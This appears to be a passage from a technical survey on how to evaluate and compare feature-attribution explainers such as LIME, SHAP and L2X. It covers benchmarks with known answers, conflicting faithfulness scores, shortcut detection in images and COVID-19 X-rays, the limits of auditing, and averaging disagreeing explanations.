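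For their own test, Camburu and colleagues adopted the selection meaning and used a model that predicts ratings from beer reviews in two stages. One network selects words from the review, and a second network predicts the rating from those words alone. The unselected words could still affect the rating, because the first network's selection could carry information about them. For example, if it selected "very" only when "good" follows, selecting "very" would also give the second network information about "good".

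To rule this out, Camburu and colleagues fed the selected words back into the model on their own and kept a review only if the model selected all of them again. They then removed the selected words one at a time. If removing a word changed the predicted rating by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, they called that word clearly relevant. They dropped reviews with no such word. They report that these filters left 23% of the reviews for the appearance model, 12% for the aroma model and 20% for the palate model. The error rates therefore apply to unusually clear-cut cases.

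The top word must then be one that the model selected, and every clearly relevant word must rank above every unselected word. The test doesn't check the order of the other selected words, and it doesn't penalise an explainer for highlighting a word that merely looks irrelevant to a person.

| Error | Explainer | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top word was unselected | LIME | 4.2% | 14.8% | 2.9% |
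| | SHAP | 4.7% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| | L2X | 6.6% | 13.0% | 12.8% |
| An unselected word outranked a clearly relevant one | LIME | 24.4% | 32.1% | 13.9% |
| | SHAP | 16.8% | 13.5% | 9.2% |
| | L2X | 28.9% | 31.6% | 29.8% |

L2X is meant to select features, so these errors are faults by its own standard. For LIME and SHAP, some may be correct contributions, like the one for "nice". Even so, SHAP had lower error rates than L2X throughout the table. Camburu and colleagues suspect that L2X does worse because the number of important features must be set in advance. They set it to 23, 18 and 13 for the three aspects, the average number of words that human annotators had highlighted, but the model selected only about 17, 11 and 9.

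Distrusting L2X because it belongs to a different family would have been right for palate. On aroma, though, LIME was about as unreliable as L2X. It put an unselected word first more than three times as often as SHAP, even though LIME and SHAP have the same aim.

In one published example, three explainers agreed on two words that the model had not selected. For a review of a beer's palate, LIME and SHAP both ranked "mouthfeel" and "lacing" as the top two words, and L2X had both in its top four. The only relevant word the model used was "gorgeous", which L2X left out of its top 13. A person would probably have accepted "mouthfeel" as a reason for a palate rating, so human judgement would have reinforced the mistake. It is unclear how often explainers share an error, because Camburu and colleagues give error rates only for each explainer separately.

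### Simulated data with known effects

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, used simulated data in which they knew the effect of every feature. They generated outcomes from the formula

Y = β₀ + β₁g(X₁) + … + βₚg(Xₚ) + noise,

so the true effect of feature j in any case is βⱼg(xⱼ). They chose linear, piecewise linear and discontinuous functions for g, and also used categorical features. In the main tests they trained neural networks on 12 features, repeated each simulation 200 times, and measured how well each explainer's scores for a feature correlated with its true effects over 1,000 test cases. The networks predicted numbers instead of classes, but Koenen and Wright argue that this matters little because most of these explainers ignore a classifier's final conversion to probabilities.

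The gradient and SmoothGrad were outliers, with correlations to the true effects that scattered around zero for continuous features and were strongly negative for binary features. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, with baselines at the feature means, tracked the true effects closely, as did the SHAP approximations built on them. Gradient times input did well when the effects were linear and worse when they weren't. A majority vote among the methods would have correctly rejected the gradient on this test.

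But the gradient worked as defined. In a simpler simulation with Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise, it gave X₁, X₂ and X₄ scores close to 1 in every case, which is the correct slope for each. Because these scores hardly vary from case to case, they can't track effects that do. The result therefore depends on what the researchers treat as the correct answer. Koenen and Wright mention one earlier benchmark that used true slopes and another that used Shapley values, and they reject slopes as a standard for explainers that divide up the output.

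The result nearly reversed when Koenen and Wright tested whether explainers could find the features that mattered. They simulated 20 features, only ten of which affected the outcome, and checked whether each explainer ranked those ten highest in each case. The gradient was almost perfect for linear effects and categorical features, and did very well on non-linear effects when training data were scarce. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had tracked the true effects well but showed significant weaknesses on this test. The SHAP approximations were the most reliable of the rest, and they beat the gradient on non-linear effects when there was plenty of data.

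The baseline probably explains much of this. If the baseline is the average, an applicant with an average income gets a contribution near zero for income, however heavily the model relies on it. The slope for income doesn't shrink this way. So the dissenting explainer was often right about which features the model uses at all, and several of the explainers that agreed with one another did worse.

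Different baselines can also change a ranking without weakening the correlation between two sets of scores. In the simpler simulation, X₂ has a mean of 2. When X₂ = 2, an ideal explainer with a baseline of zero gives it a score of 2, and one with a baseline at the mean gives it 0. The two explainers' scores for X₂ correlate perfectly across all cases because they differ by a constant, but when X₂ = 2, it may rank first with one explainer and last with the other.

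Koenen and Wright reproduce the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found on COMPAS, and conclude that different baselines cause most disagreement of this kind. Their simulations can't establish this for real data, because they leave out interactions and correlated features, which in theory are two of the main causes. The known answers also describe the data rather than the trained network. If a network has learned a weak effect badly, a faithful explanation of that network will correlate poorly with the true effect and receive a low score.

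### Scoring each explainer on its own

An alternative approach checks each explanation against the model's behaviour, without known answers or comparisons between methods. One such score, PGI, measures how much the output changes when the features an explanation ranks highest are altered. Another, PGU, does the same for the lowest-ranked features, like Han and colleagues' test.

Han and colleagues found that such scores can favour particular explainers, and Rawal and colleagues show why. Many of these scores measure how well an explanation predicts the model's output on a set of artificial inputs, and LIME, SHAP and the gradient each fit the model best on one such set. In Rawal and colleagues' experiments, even an explainer that returned random scores did well on PGI and PGU.

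Their alternative, AXE, uses only real cases. It keeps the top n features of an explanation, finds the k cases in the dataset most similar on those features, and checks whether the model's predictions for those neighbours match its prediction for the original case. For example, if the top features in the explanation of a refusal are income and debt, AXE checks whether the classifier also refused applicants with similar incomes and debts.

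Rawal and colleagues applied AXE to their diabetes example, with n = 4 and k = 5. SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4. SHAP got the best score, although it had given body mass index the opposite sign from LIME and Integrated Gradients. This doesn't show that SHAP had the sign right, because AXE chooses the top features by the size of their attributions and ignores the signs.

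They also tested AXE on classifiers built to fool LIME or SHAP. These classifiers use race or sex to make decisions about real people but switch to a harmless feature on the artificial inputs that the targeted explainer generates. LIME or SHAP then ranks the harmless feature as most important, which is true for the artificial inputs but not for real people. In ten tests on lending and criminal justice data, AXE always scored the correct explanation above the false ones. PGI failed in three tests and PGU in seven. PGI scored the false explanation higher for both COMPAS classifiers built to fool SHAP, so an auditor who used PGI to check SHAP would have been wrongly reassured.

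Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, present the same results as a way to distinguish models that make similar predictions in different ways. They object to grading explanations by how closely their feature rankings match the ranking given by a linear model's coefficients, because this ignores large differences between models. For example, coefficients of 0.5 and 0.3 give the same ranking as 0.7 and 0.3, although the relative importance of the two features differs.

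However, the ten tests were easy for AXE because a single feature determined every decision. AXE scores an explanation by how well its features predict the model's output, whether or not the model uses them. If postcode is closely related to income, applicants from similar postcodes will mostly have received the same decision. An explanation that wrongly attributes the decisions to postcode could then score almost as well as one that attributes them to income, and banks often need to tell these two explanations apart.

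### Rebuilding the model from its explanations

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose another test. If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, it should be possible to reconstruct the model's predictions from the explanation. For SHAP and LIME, they divide each feature's values into 20 bins, average the feature's scores in each bin and join the averages into a curve. To predict a new case, they add a constant to the heights of the curves at that case's values.

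The quality score is R², the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the reconstruction reproduces on unseen cases. A negative score means the reconstruction does worse than always guessing the average. The method also covers partial dependence and a related method, accumulated local effects (ALE), which adds up small changes in the output among cases with similar feature values.

| Explainer | R² with curves as given | R² with curves rescaled |
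|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| ALE | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Partial dependence | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| LIME | 0.54 | 0.76 |

These are averages over 13 real datasets and four types of model. LIME is an outlier in the first column, but most of the gap disappears when Selbæk and Hammer fit a multiplier to each curve. LIME's curves therefore contained much of the right information, but at the wrong scale. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the scale error to LIME's fitting procedure, which shrinks its coefficients.

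Selbæk and Hammer also made nine synthetic designs in which they set the correlation between features and the strength of the interactions. They prove that when features are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive approximation of the model, so SHAP can't do better. In all five designs with independent features, SHAP was slightly worse, by 0.005 on average. SHAP did better on 12 of the 13 real datasets, by 0.096 on average. They attribute the reversal to correlated features, so which explainer is better may depend on the dataset.

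A badly built reconstruction can give a good score to a worthless explanation. Selbæk and Hammer warn against predicting a new case by averaging the totals of nearby cases' SHAP scores. Each total equals that case's prediction minus the average prediction, however the credit is divided among the features, so invented scores with the same totals would predict just as well. Their own score does fall when the explanation is scrambled. When they shuffled the values along each curve, R² dropped from 0.80 to −0.42 for SHAP and from 0.70 to −0.65 for partial dependence.

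Even a sound reconstruction tests an explainer over a whole dataset, so it can't show which of two explanations is right for one refused applicant. Because the reconstruction only adds up separate effects, an explainer also gets no credit for reporting interactions correctly.

### Scores that conflict with one another

Barr and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared scores meant to measure the faithfulness of explanations for classifiers of tabular data. The scores disagreed, as explanation methods can, so users still could not tell which explanation was the most faithful.

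Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, found the same on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, LATEC, applies 20 scores to 17 explainers on images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds (sets of points that describe a shape), and covers 7,560 combinations. Eleven of the scores measure faithfulness, six measure whether an explanation stays stable when the input changes slightly, and three measure the explanation's complexity.

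On images, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, ranked first of 17 methods on one faithfulness score and eleventh or lower on the other ten. For occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and one relative of Grad-CAM, the ranks from different scores were significantly closer together than random ranks in only about 27% of cases. Expected Gradients, also called Grad-SHAP, did best overall on faithfulness and stability, and Klein and colleagues recommend it as a first choice, but its faithfulness ranks on images ranged from first to eleventh.

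LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on Krishna and colleagues' photographs, but by LATEC's faithfulness scores they were among the worst explainers on images, with median ranks of 16 and 15 out of 17. This may be because both score whole regions, while many of the tests alter individual pixels or small patches. On point clouds, however, LIME had the best average rank for faithfulness. Klein and colleagues respond to the conflicts by reporting each explainer's average rank over many scores, along with the spread. An average can still mislead if several of the scores share a bias.

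Selbæk and Hammer tested the scores themselves against a known answer. They added increasing amounts of noise to the curves of each explanation, and finally shuffled the curves, so that they knew which version was better. They recorded how often each score ranked the intact version higher. Random ranking would do so half the time.

| Score | What it measures | Prefers intact to noisy | Prefers intact to shuffled |
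|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether masking a group of features moves the output in line with their scores | 94–99% | 99.8% |
| Selbæk and Hammer's R² | Whether the explanation can rebuild the predictions | 93–98% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | How little the explanation changes under small changes to the input | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | Whether small random changes to the input move the output as the scores imply | 76–96% | 35% |
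| Sparseness | How far the scores concentrate on a few features | 36–37% | 29% |
| Complexity | How thinly the scores spread over many features (lower is better) | 33–34% | 28% |

A shuffled explanation got a better infidelity score than the intact one about two times in three. Damaged explanations consistently got better sparseness and complexity scores, because noise tends to exaggerate a few features and so concentrates the attribution on them. Neither sparseness nor complexity is meant to measure faithfulness, but benchmarks often report them beside metrics that are, so a reader could mistake a better score for a better explanation.

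The three successful scores need some caution too. Selbæk and Hammer damaged the same curves they use to compute their own score, which may have helped that score succeed. Max-sensitivity did well because noise makes an explanation unstable, but it would give a perfect mark to an explainer that returned the same scores for every applicant.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that faithfulness scores conflict mostly because they are based on different tests, not because of measurement error. The scores share a general standard, that an explanation should be accurate about the model, but this standard is incomplete until somebody specifies how to test it. If this is right, computing more scores won't resolve the conflict, and the user has to decide which test matches the question.

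### What a dissenting explainer proves

When two explainers name the same feature and a third names another, the outputs alone don't show how likely the third is to be wrong, because that depends partly on whether the first two make the same errors. The invented figures from earlier can illustrate this if we add a third explainer that is also right 80% of the time. If all three err independently, the first two are right with probability 0.97 and the third with probability 0.03. If the first two always err together, they count as one explainer, and the shared answer and the third explainer's answer are each right with probability 0.45. In the remaining 10% of cases, all three are wrong.

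When one explainer disagrees with the others, they must differ in definition, settings or accuracy. In Koenen and Wright's simulations, the explainers differed in definition, and the gradient was wrong for one question and right for another. In Camburu and colleagues' test, L2X made real errors by its own standard, but they could be identified only by checking it against the known answers. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to test an explainer, but not a good enough reason to discard it.

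In one simple test, an engineer could give the bank's classifier an extra column of random numbers that its code discards before making a prediction. The correct score for that column is zero under every masking rule and interaction rule described earlier, so an explainer that keeps giving it a substantial score as the number of samples grows is faulty. An explainer that passes could still divide the credit wrongly between income and postcode, because the test reveals only errors about features the classifier ignores.

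## Whether comparison exposes an unsound classifier, tested with planted faults

Researchers have argued since at least 2016 that explanations can expose a classifier's shortcuts. To test this, they build or choose a classifier with a known fault and check whether explainers reveal it, or whether people using the explainers can find it.

### Early tests with LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested explanation methods with simulated users. They trained classifiers on reviews of books and DVDs and declared a random quarter of the features untrustworthy. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. The simulated user judged each prediction from an explanation of at most ten features, and LIME gave the best results for every classifier.

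Part of LIME's lead came from the rules of the test. LIME returns weights, so its user could discount the untrustworthy features and check whether the rest still supported the prediction. Two of the three rival methods returned features without weights, so their user distrusted any prediction whose list contained an untrustworthy feature. A random list of ten features contains at least one untrustworthy feature 94% of the time, so the user who saw random lists distrusted nearly every prediction.

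In a second simulation, the user had to choose between two classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features that were twice as common in one class as in the other in the training and validation data, but equally common in both classes in the test data. They trained pairs of random forests with validation accuracies within 0.1% of each other and test accuracies at least 5% apart. The user picked the better forest more often with LIME than with an explainer that removes the most influential words one by one, and did barely better than guessing with a gradient-based explainer. Both simulations assume that the user recognizes an untrustworthy feature on sight.

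Volunteers with no training in machine learning compared the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" with a version trained with much of that material removed. The original was more accurate on held-out newsgroup posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on a new collection of web pages about religion (57.3% against 69.0%). After seeing explanations of a few posts, the volunteers usually chose the version that did better on the web pages, and they did so most often when the explanations came from LIME.

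Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier before seeing LIME's explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. No control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look.

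In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) tested people on faults less obvious than a wolf classifier's reliance on snow. They trained a good network and a worse one for each of two tasks. For Amazon reviews, they stopped training the worse network after one pass through the data instead of eight. For scientific abstracts, they trained it on one narrow topic from each of computer science, mathematics and physics. Participants saw a text that both networks had put in the same class, with up to three highlighted passages for each network, and chose the more reasonable network. Correct answers scored 1 if confident and 0.5 if hesitant, wrong answers scored −1 or −0.5 on the same basis, and no preference scored 0.

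On the Amazon reviews, the nine highlighting methods averaged between −0.07 and 0.07, and even the best did not significantly beat random highlighting. On the abstracts, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that highlights phrases did best, averaging 0.12. It reached 0.24 when both networks had classified the text correctly, but no method clearly helped when both were wrong. Participants also tended to prefer the explanation that highlighted more text.

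These results are much weaker than those from the newsgroups, probably because the faults were less visible. A network that stopped training early may pick out relevant words but weigh them badly, and three highlighted passages won't show the bad weighting.

### Shortcuts the tester knows

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues planted a shortcut in photographs by placing every bird against sky and every dog against bamboo. They then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. It scored 97% on pictures of the backgrounds without animals, so it had learned the backgrounds.

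They explained its predictions with 15 methods, including the gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP, and compared each heat map with a mask that covered only the background. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images' brightness, contrast and local structure and equals 1 for identical images. Thirteen of the methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. Explainers with quite different definitions therefore agreed on the shortcut, as expected when the explainers are faithful and the classifier is unsound.

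The 54 participants in the accompanying study, who acted as quality testers, were less decisive. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model for sale. The median rating for the model with the shortcut was 2 with either the gradient or SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. Most participants said that the heat maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model.

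Adebayo and colleagues also replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the top layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that passes only positive signals back through the network, and several related methods produced almost the same maps as before. This is a serious problem for comparison, because the methods' maps would agree with one another even when the network's upper layers were random, and a user could take that agreement for confirmation.

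In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added the control missing from the earlier test, a classifier that ignores the shortcut. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

To verify that a classifier relied on the shortcut, they added it to images that the classifier had put in other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class associated with the shortcut. They called a classifier "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time and "normal" if it happened less than 10% for every shortcut. The table gives the similarity between each explainer's map and an ideal map that marks only the tag. Every image contained the tag, but only the spurious classifier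 relied on it.

| Explainer | Hands, spurious | Hands, normal | Knees, spurious | Knees, normal | Dogs, spurious | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

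All four explainers marked the tag when the classifier relied on it, but they also marked it when the classifier did not. On the dog photographs, the scores were almost the same for both classifiers, and the gradient's score was higher for the normal one. A person who compared the four maps would have found agreement on the tag in both cases and might have rejected a sound classifier.

The explainers may still have been faithful by their own definitions. A gradient can be large at the tag's pixels even if adding the whole tag rarely changes the predicted class. Guided backpropagation scored highest for the spurious classifiers, but it also had the highest or joint highest tendency to raise false alarms, which fits the finding that it is insensitive to a network's upper layers.

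Adding the tag and checking whether the prediction changed separated the two kinds of classifier much better than any heat map did. A tester who already suspects a shortcut can run that test directly. Explainers are more useful if they can suggest a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

### Shortcuts the tester does not know

An engineer who doesn't know about the hospital tag may examine only images without it. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues used tag-free images to compare the explanation maps for a classifier that relied on the tag with those for a normal classifier. If the two maps for an image look alike, the engineer can't tell from them that anything is wrong. The similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42 for the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and between 0.64 and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. The researchers concluded that none of the methods could reliably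 reveal an unknown shortcut.

A similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak by the rule of thumb that Adebayo and colleagues used, so three of the explainers produced different maps for the two classifiers. That difference alone does not show that comparison exposes an unsound classifier. Two normal networks trained from different starting weights would also produce somewhat different maps, and an engineer usually has only one classifier and no normal one to compare it with.

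The blurred background was harder to detect than the tag or the stripes, even for a tester who knew about it. A heat map can mark the background but cannot show that the blur is what matters there.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5, and warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. Among those who were not warned, the median rating of the spurious classifier was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation tested, including SmoothGrad. The explanations made people more cautious, but not cautious enough to reject the classifier.

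A warning did not help the people who used SmoothGrad, whose median stayed at 3. The median fell to 2 only for those who used TCAV, which measures how far a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. TCAV can therefore test for a hospital tag only if someone thinks to supply pictures of hospital tags.

The 2020 and 2022 tests measured how similar heat maps look and how people rate models, and other researchers soon questioned the similarity measure. Neither test gives a detection rate, the share of unsound classifiers that an explainer would reveal.

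### A dispute over how to score the tests

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, checked the scoring method with made-up explainers. An ideal one always marked a planted stripe when the classifier relied on it, and another returned pure noise. On the measure for known shortcuts, the noise scored 0.965, almost as high as the ideal explainer's 1.000. Adebayo and colleagues had reported similarities close to zero for random images. The scale of the noise probably explains the difference, since SSIM depends on how large an image's variations are compared with the range of values SSIM assumes.

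The score also depends on the reference mask. In their 2020 test, Adebayo and colleagues used a second mask, which weighted the background by the explainer's own map of that background without the animal. All 15 methods scored at least 0.78 on it. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, scored 0.98 on this mask and 0.075 on the plain one. Scoring against the second mask partly compares an explainer with itself, so a high score may show only that the map hardly changes when an animal appears.

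*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) used a planted shortcut of the same kind to check its own tests of faithfulness. A smoothed and squared version of Integrated Gradients beat the ordinary version both on those tests and on similarity to the shortcut. The opposite happened in 2020, when squared SmoothGrad scored 0.063 on similarity to the plain mask and ordinary SmoothGrad scored 0.63. A ranking based on SSIM can therefore depend as much on a heat map's style as on its content.

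Cardozo and colleagues proposed replacing SSIM with a detector. For each type of shortcut, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. Using 70 networks of each kind, they trained the detector to tell from a single explanation which kind of network had produced it. They tested the detector on the remaining 60 networks. The score is the detector's accuracy, and guessing gives 0.5.

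The networks classified simple shapes, and the shortcuts were a small square in one corner, a vertical stripe, or noise over the whole image. The table shows the accuracy of detectors that used Integrated Gradients maps. The "shortcut class" is the one whose training images contained the shortcut.

| Images explained | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut class, shortcut present | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
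| Shortcut class, shortcut absent | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Other classes, shortcut present | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Other classes, shortcut absent | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| All images | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

Heat maps thus contained information about the shortcut even when the shortcut was absent from the image. On a second dataset, of three-dimensional shapes, the detector was often 100% accurate. Cardozo and colleagues add that a person would see no sign of a fault in some of those maps, which is consistent with the poor results of the human studies.

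But the shortcut was not entirely unknown, because the detector had learned from 140 networks labelled by whether they relied on that shortcut. A bank that wanted to use this method to check whether its classifier relies on postcode would already have to suspect postcode, because it would first need to train many classifiers that rely on it and many that don't.

### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

Shortcuts in real data are not labeled in advance. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers and radiologists reported AI systems that accurately detected the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the systems had learned something other than signs of disease. Many had been trained on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources would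 predict the label just as accurately as signs of disease would.

The first evidence came from new datasets, not from an explainer. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers' models performed worse on these datasets. This suggested a shortcut but did not identify it, because accuracy can also fall when a new hospital has different patients or equipment.

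They then looked for the cause in three ways. First, they used saliency maps, which highlight the regions of an image that most influenced a model's prediction. These sometimes marked the lungs and sometimes text, arrows or the corners of the image. Someone who had seen only the maps that marked the lungs might have approved the models. The researchers also used generative methods, which transform an image and can show what changes would make the model classify a negative X-ray as positive. Finally, they edited images by hand and checked how the models' predictions changed.

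The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where the team worked, lists text markers and patient positioning among the shortcuts. The three methods gave different kinds of evidence. A map that marks a text label only suggests that the classifier uses it, since Adebayo and colleagues found that explainers can mark a tag that the classifier ignores. Editing the label tests whether it affects the prediction, and the poor results at new hospitals show that the problem has practical consequences.

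Good results at another hospital would not have shown that the models used medically relevant signs. DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts may work at other hospitals too.

Some shortcuts in X-rays have no location. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that respond to only one property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If such a model can tell positive X-rays from negative ones better than chance, the dataset contains that shortcut. The test found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset, and neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. As with the sepia-toned photographs, several heat maps could agree and still miss such a shortcut. However, the dataset test can't show whether a particular classifier uses a shortcut in the dataset.

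### Disagreement as a warning of error

So far the evidence for a shortcut has been what the explainers agree on. A stronger claim is that disagreement between explainers is a sign of a wrong prediction or an unsound classifier. The tests with planted shortcuts do not settle this, because Adebayo et al. and Cardozo et al. scored each explainer separately, but some results count against it. In Ross et al.'s experiment with digits, LIME and the gradient agreed on the grey patch even though the prediction was wrong and the classifier was unsound.

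There is also a theoretical reason to expect explainers to agree about many shortcuts. Suppose an unsound classifier outputs 3 times a postcode score. With a baseline of 0 and a postcode score of 1, postcode gets 3 under all three interaction rules, so the explainers agree. Now suppose a sound classifier outputs 3 times the product of income and job security, each measured so that this applicant scores 1. Income gets 0, 1.5 or 3 depending on the rule, so the explainers disagree even though the classifier is sound.

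The reverse can happen as well, since a shortcut may interact with other features. A researcher testing whether disagreement reveals unsoundness therefore has to hold complexity fixed. Neely and colleagues found much more disagreement on a transformer than on a simple network without any planted fault, so comparing those two designs would not work. It would be better to compare pairs of networks with the same design, one trained with a shortcut and one without. Cardozo and colleagues' 200 networks for each shortcut would be suitable. The researcher could run several explainers on every network, compute the average rank correlation between their explanations, and see how well it separates the two groups.

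Wrong predictions need a different test. Errors are usually rare, so if explainers also disagree on many correct predictions, most disagreements can be false alarms. Suppose a bank's classifier is wrong on 5% of applicants, and its explainers disagree on 60% of the wrong predictions and 30% of the right ones. Among 1,000 applicants, disagreement would flag 30 wrong predictions and 285 right ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would point to an error.

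To be useful, disagreement between explainers would also have to provide information that the classifier's score doesn't. A bank that lends at a probability of 0.50 already knows that a score of 0.51 is less certain than a score of 0.95. If explainers disagree mostly about applicants near the threshold, the bank could get the same warning from the score alone.

Wrong labels in the training data may be even harder to detect. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network with 10% of its training images mislabeled. They compared its explanation maps for those images with maps from a network trained on correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all the methods tested. If each explainer's map barely changes, the differences between explainers can't change much either.

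### How much a local explanation can reveal

Finding a shortcut requires knowing how a classifier behaves on many inputs, but most explainers describe only one prediction. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) define when such an explanation reveals anything more general. They start with a set of functions that the classifier might be. The classifier's prediction for one input rules out every function that gives a different prediction, and the explanation rules out every function that would have a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the functions that match both the prediction and the explanation are less complex, as a set, than the functions that match the prediction.

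They measure complexity by how well the functions can fit random labels. For n sample points x₁ to xₙ and random signs σ₁ to σₙ, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, the Rademacher complexity of a set 𝓕 is

Rₙ(𝓕) = E[ max over f in 𝓕 of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ].

(Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, since there may be no best function.) If the classifier is linear, its prediction and gradient at one point determine it. Only one function remains, so the complexity is zero and the gradient is informative.

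If the function may also have tiny wiggles around a straight line, the gradient is no longer informative. We can bend the function that best fits the random labels in a very small region around the applicant until its gradient there matches the explanation. Its values at the sample points stay the same, so it fits the labels as well as before. The same argument applies to the set of all differentiable functions with bounded outputs. SHAP scores are uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for trees of small depth.

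Running more explainers doesn't necessarily help, because some of them use the same derivatives. Günther and colleagues analyse each explainer separately, so they don't show whether explainers of very different types could be informative together.

The result also depends on assuming little about the classifier. The set of all differentiable functions includes many that no training procedure would produce, and a developer may have good reason to rule them out. An explanation that is uninformative in this sense can still suggest a useful test, as when a heat map of one X-ray prompts somebody to edit the text marker.

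Outsiders are in a weaker position, because they often can't edit inputs and rerun the classifier. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, consider an auditor who sees only a sample of cases with their predictions and explanations. Each explanation gives a simple rule and the region around the case where that rule is supposed to match the classifier. The auditor wants to estimate how often the rules fail, but can check each rule only against other sampled cases that fall inside its region.

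The amount of data required depends on λ, the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region covers. For any auditor, some classifier and explainer exist for which the estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time if the number of cases is no more than

c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε)),

where ε is the larger of the two error tolerances and c₀ and c₁ are constants. For small tolerances, the requirement grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also describe an auditing procedure that succeeds with an amount of data proportional to 1/λ, apart from logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't depend on λ.

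In high dimensions, λ can be extremely small. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the middle sphere belongs to a different class from the other two. Any linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in its region or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that maximum coverage is about one case in 1.2 billion.

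The result covers LIME, gradient explainers and others that describe a local region, but not SHAP. If two explainers gave such an auditor conflicting explanations, the auditor would usually have no nearby cases to show which one matched the classifier. A provider can also build a classifier to mislead explainers, so agreement among them would not reassure an auditor who distrusts the provider. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model.

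## Experiments in combining disagreeing explanations

A bank that runs five explainers on a refused application usually wants to give the applicant one explanation. It can pick one of the five explanations or combine them, and researchers call combining them aggregation.

### Normalising and averaging

Different explainers score features in different units, so the bank has to put the scores on a common scale before it can average them. *MESD* (2026), which proposes a measure of how fairly explanations treat subgroups of people, follows a common recipe. It divides each explainer's scores by the sum of their absolute values, then takes a weighted average:

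φ_ens(x) = Σ wₑ φₑ(x), with every wₑ ≥ 0 and Σ wₑ = 1.

Equal weights give the plain average. For explainers A and B in the earlier loan example, the result is as follows.

| Feature | A, normalised | B, normalised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Debt | −0.31 | −0.38 | −0.34 |
| Age | 0.10 | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| Tenure | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Region | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

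Age comes last in the average, although A and B both ranked it above tenure. Its two scores have opposite signs and nearly cancel.

In *NormEnsembleXAI*, Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek (2024) warn about this kind of cancellation and about a problem with normalisation. They compared three methods: subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, subtracting the median and dividing by the interquartile range, and dividing by the standard deviation alone. The first two can change a score's sign. A's normalised scores in the table average 0.076, so subtracting the mean would make tenure's 0.05 negative, and a feature that counted for the applicant would seem to count against them.

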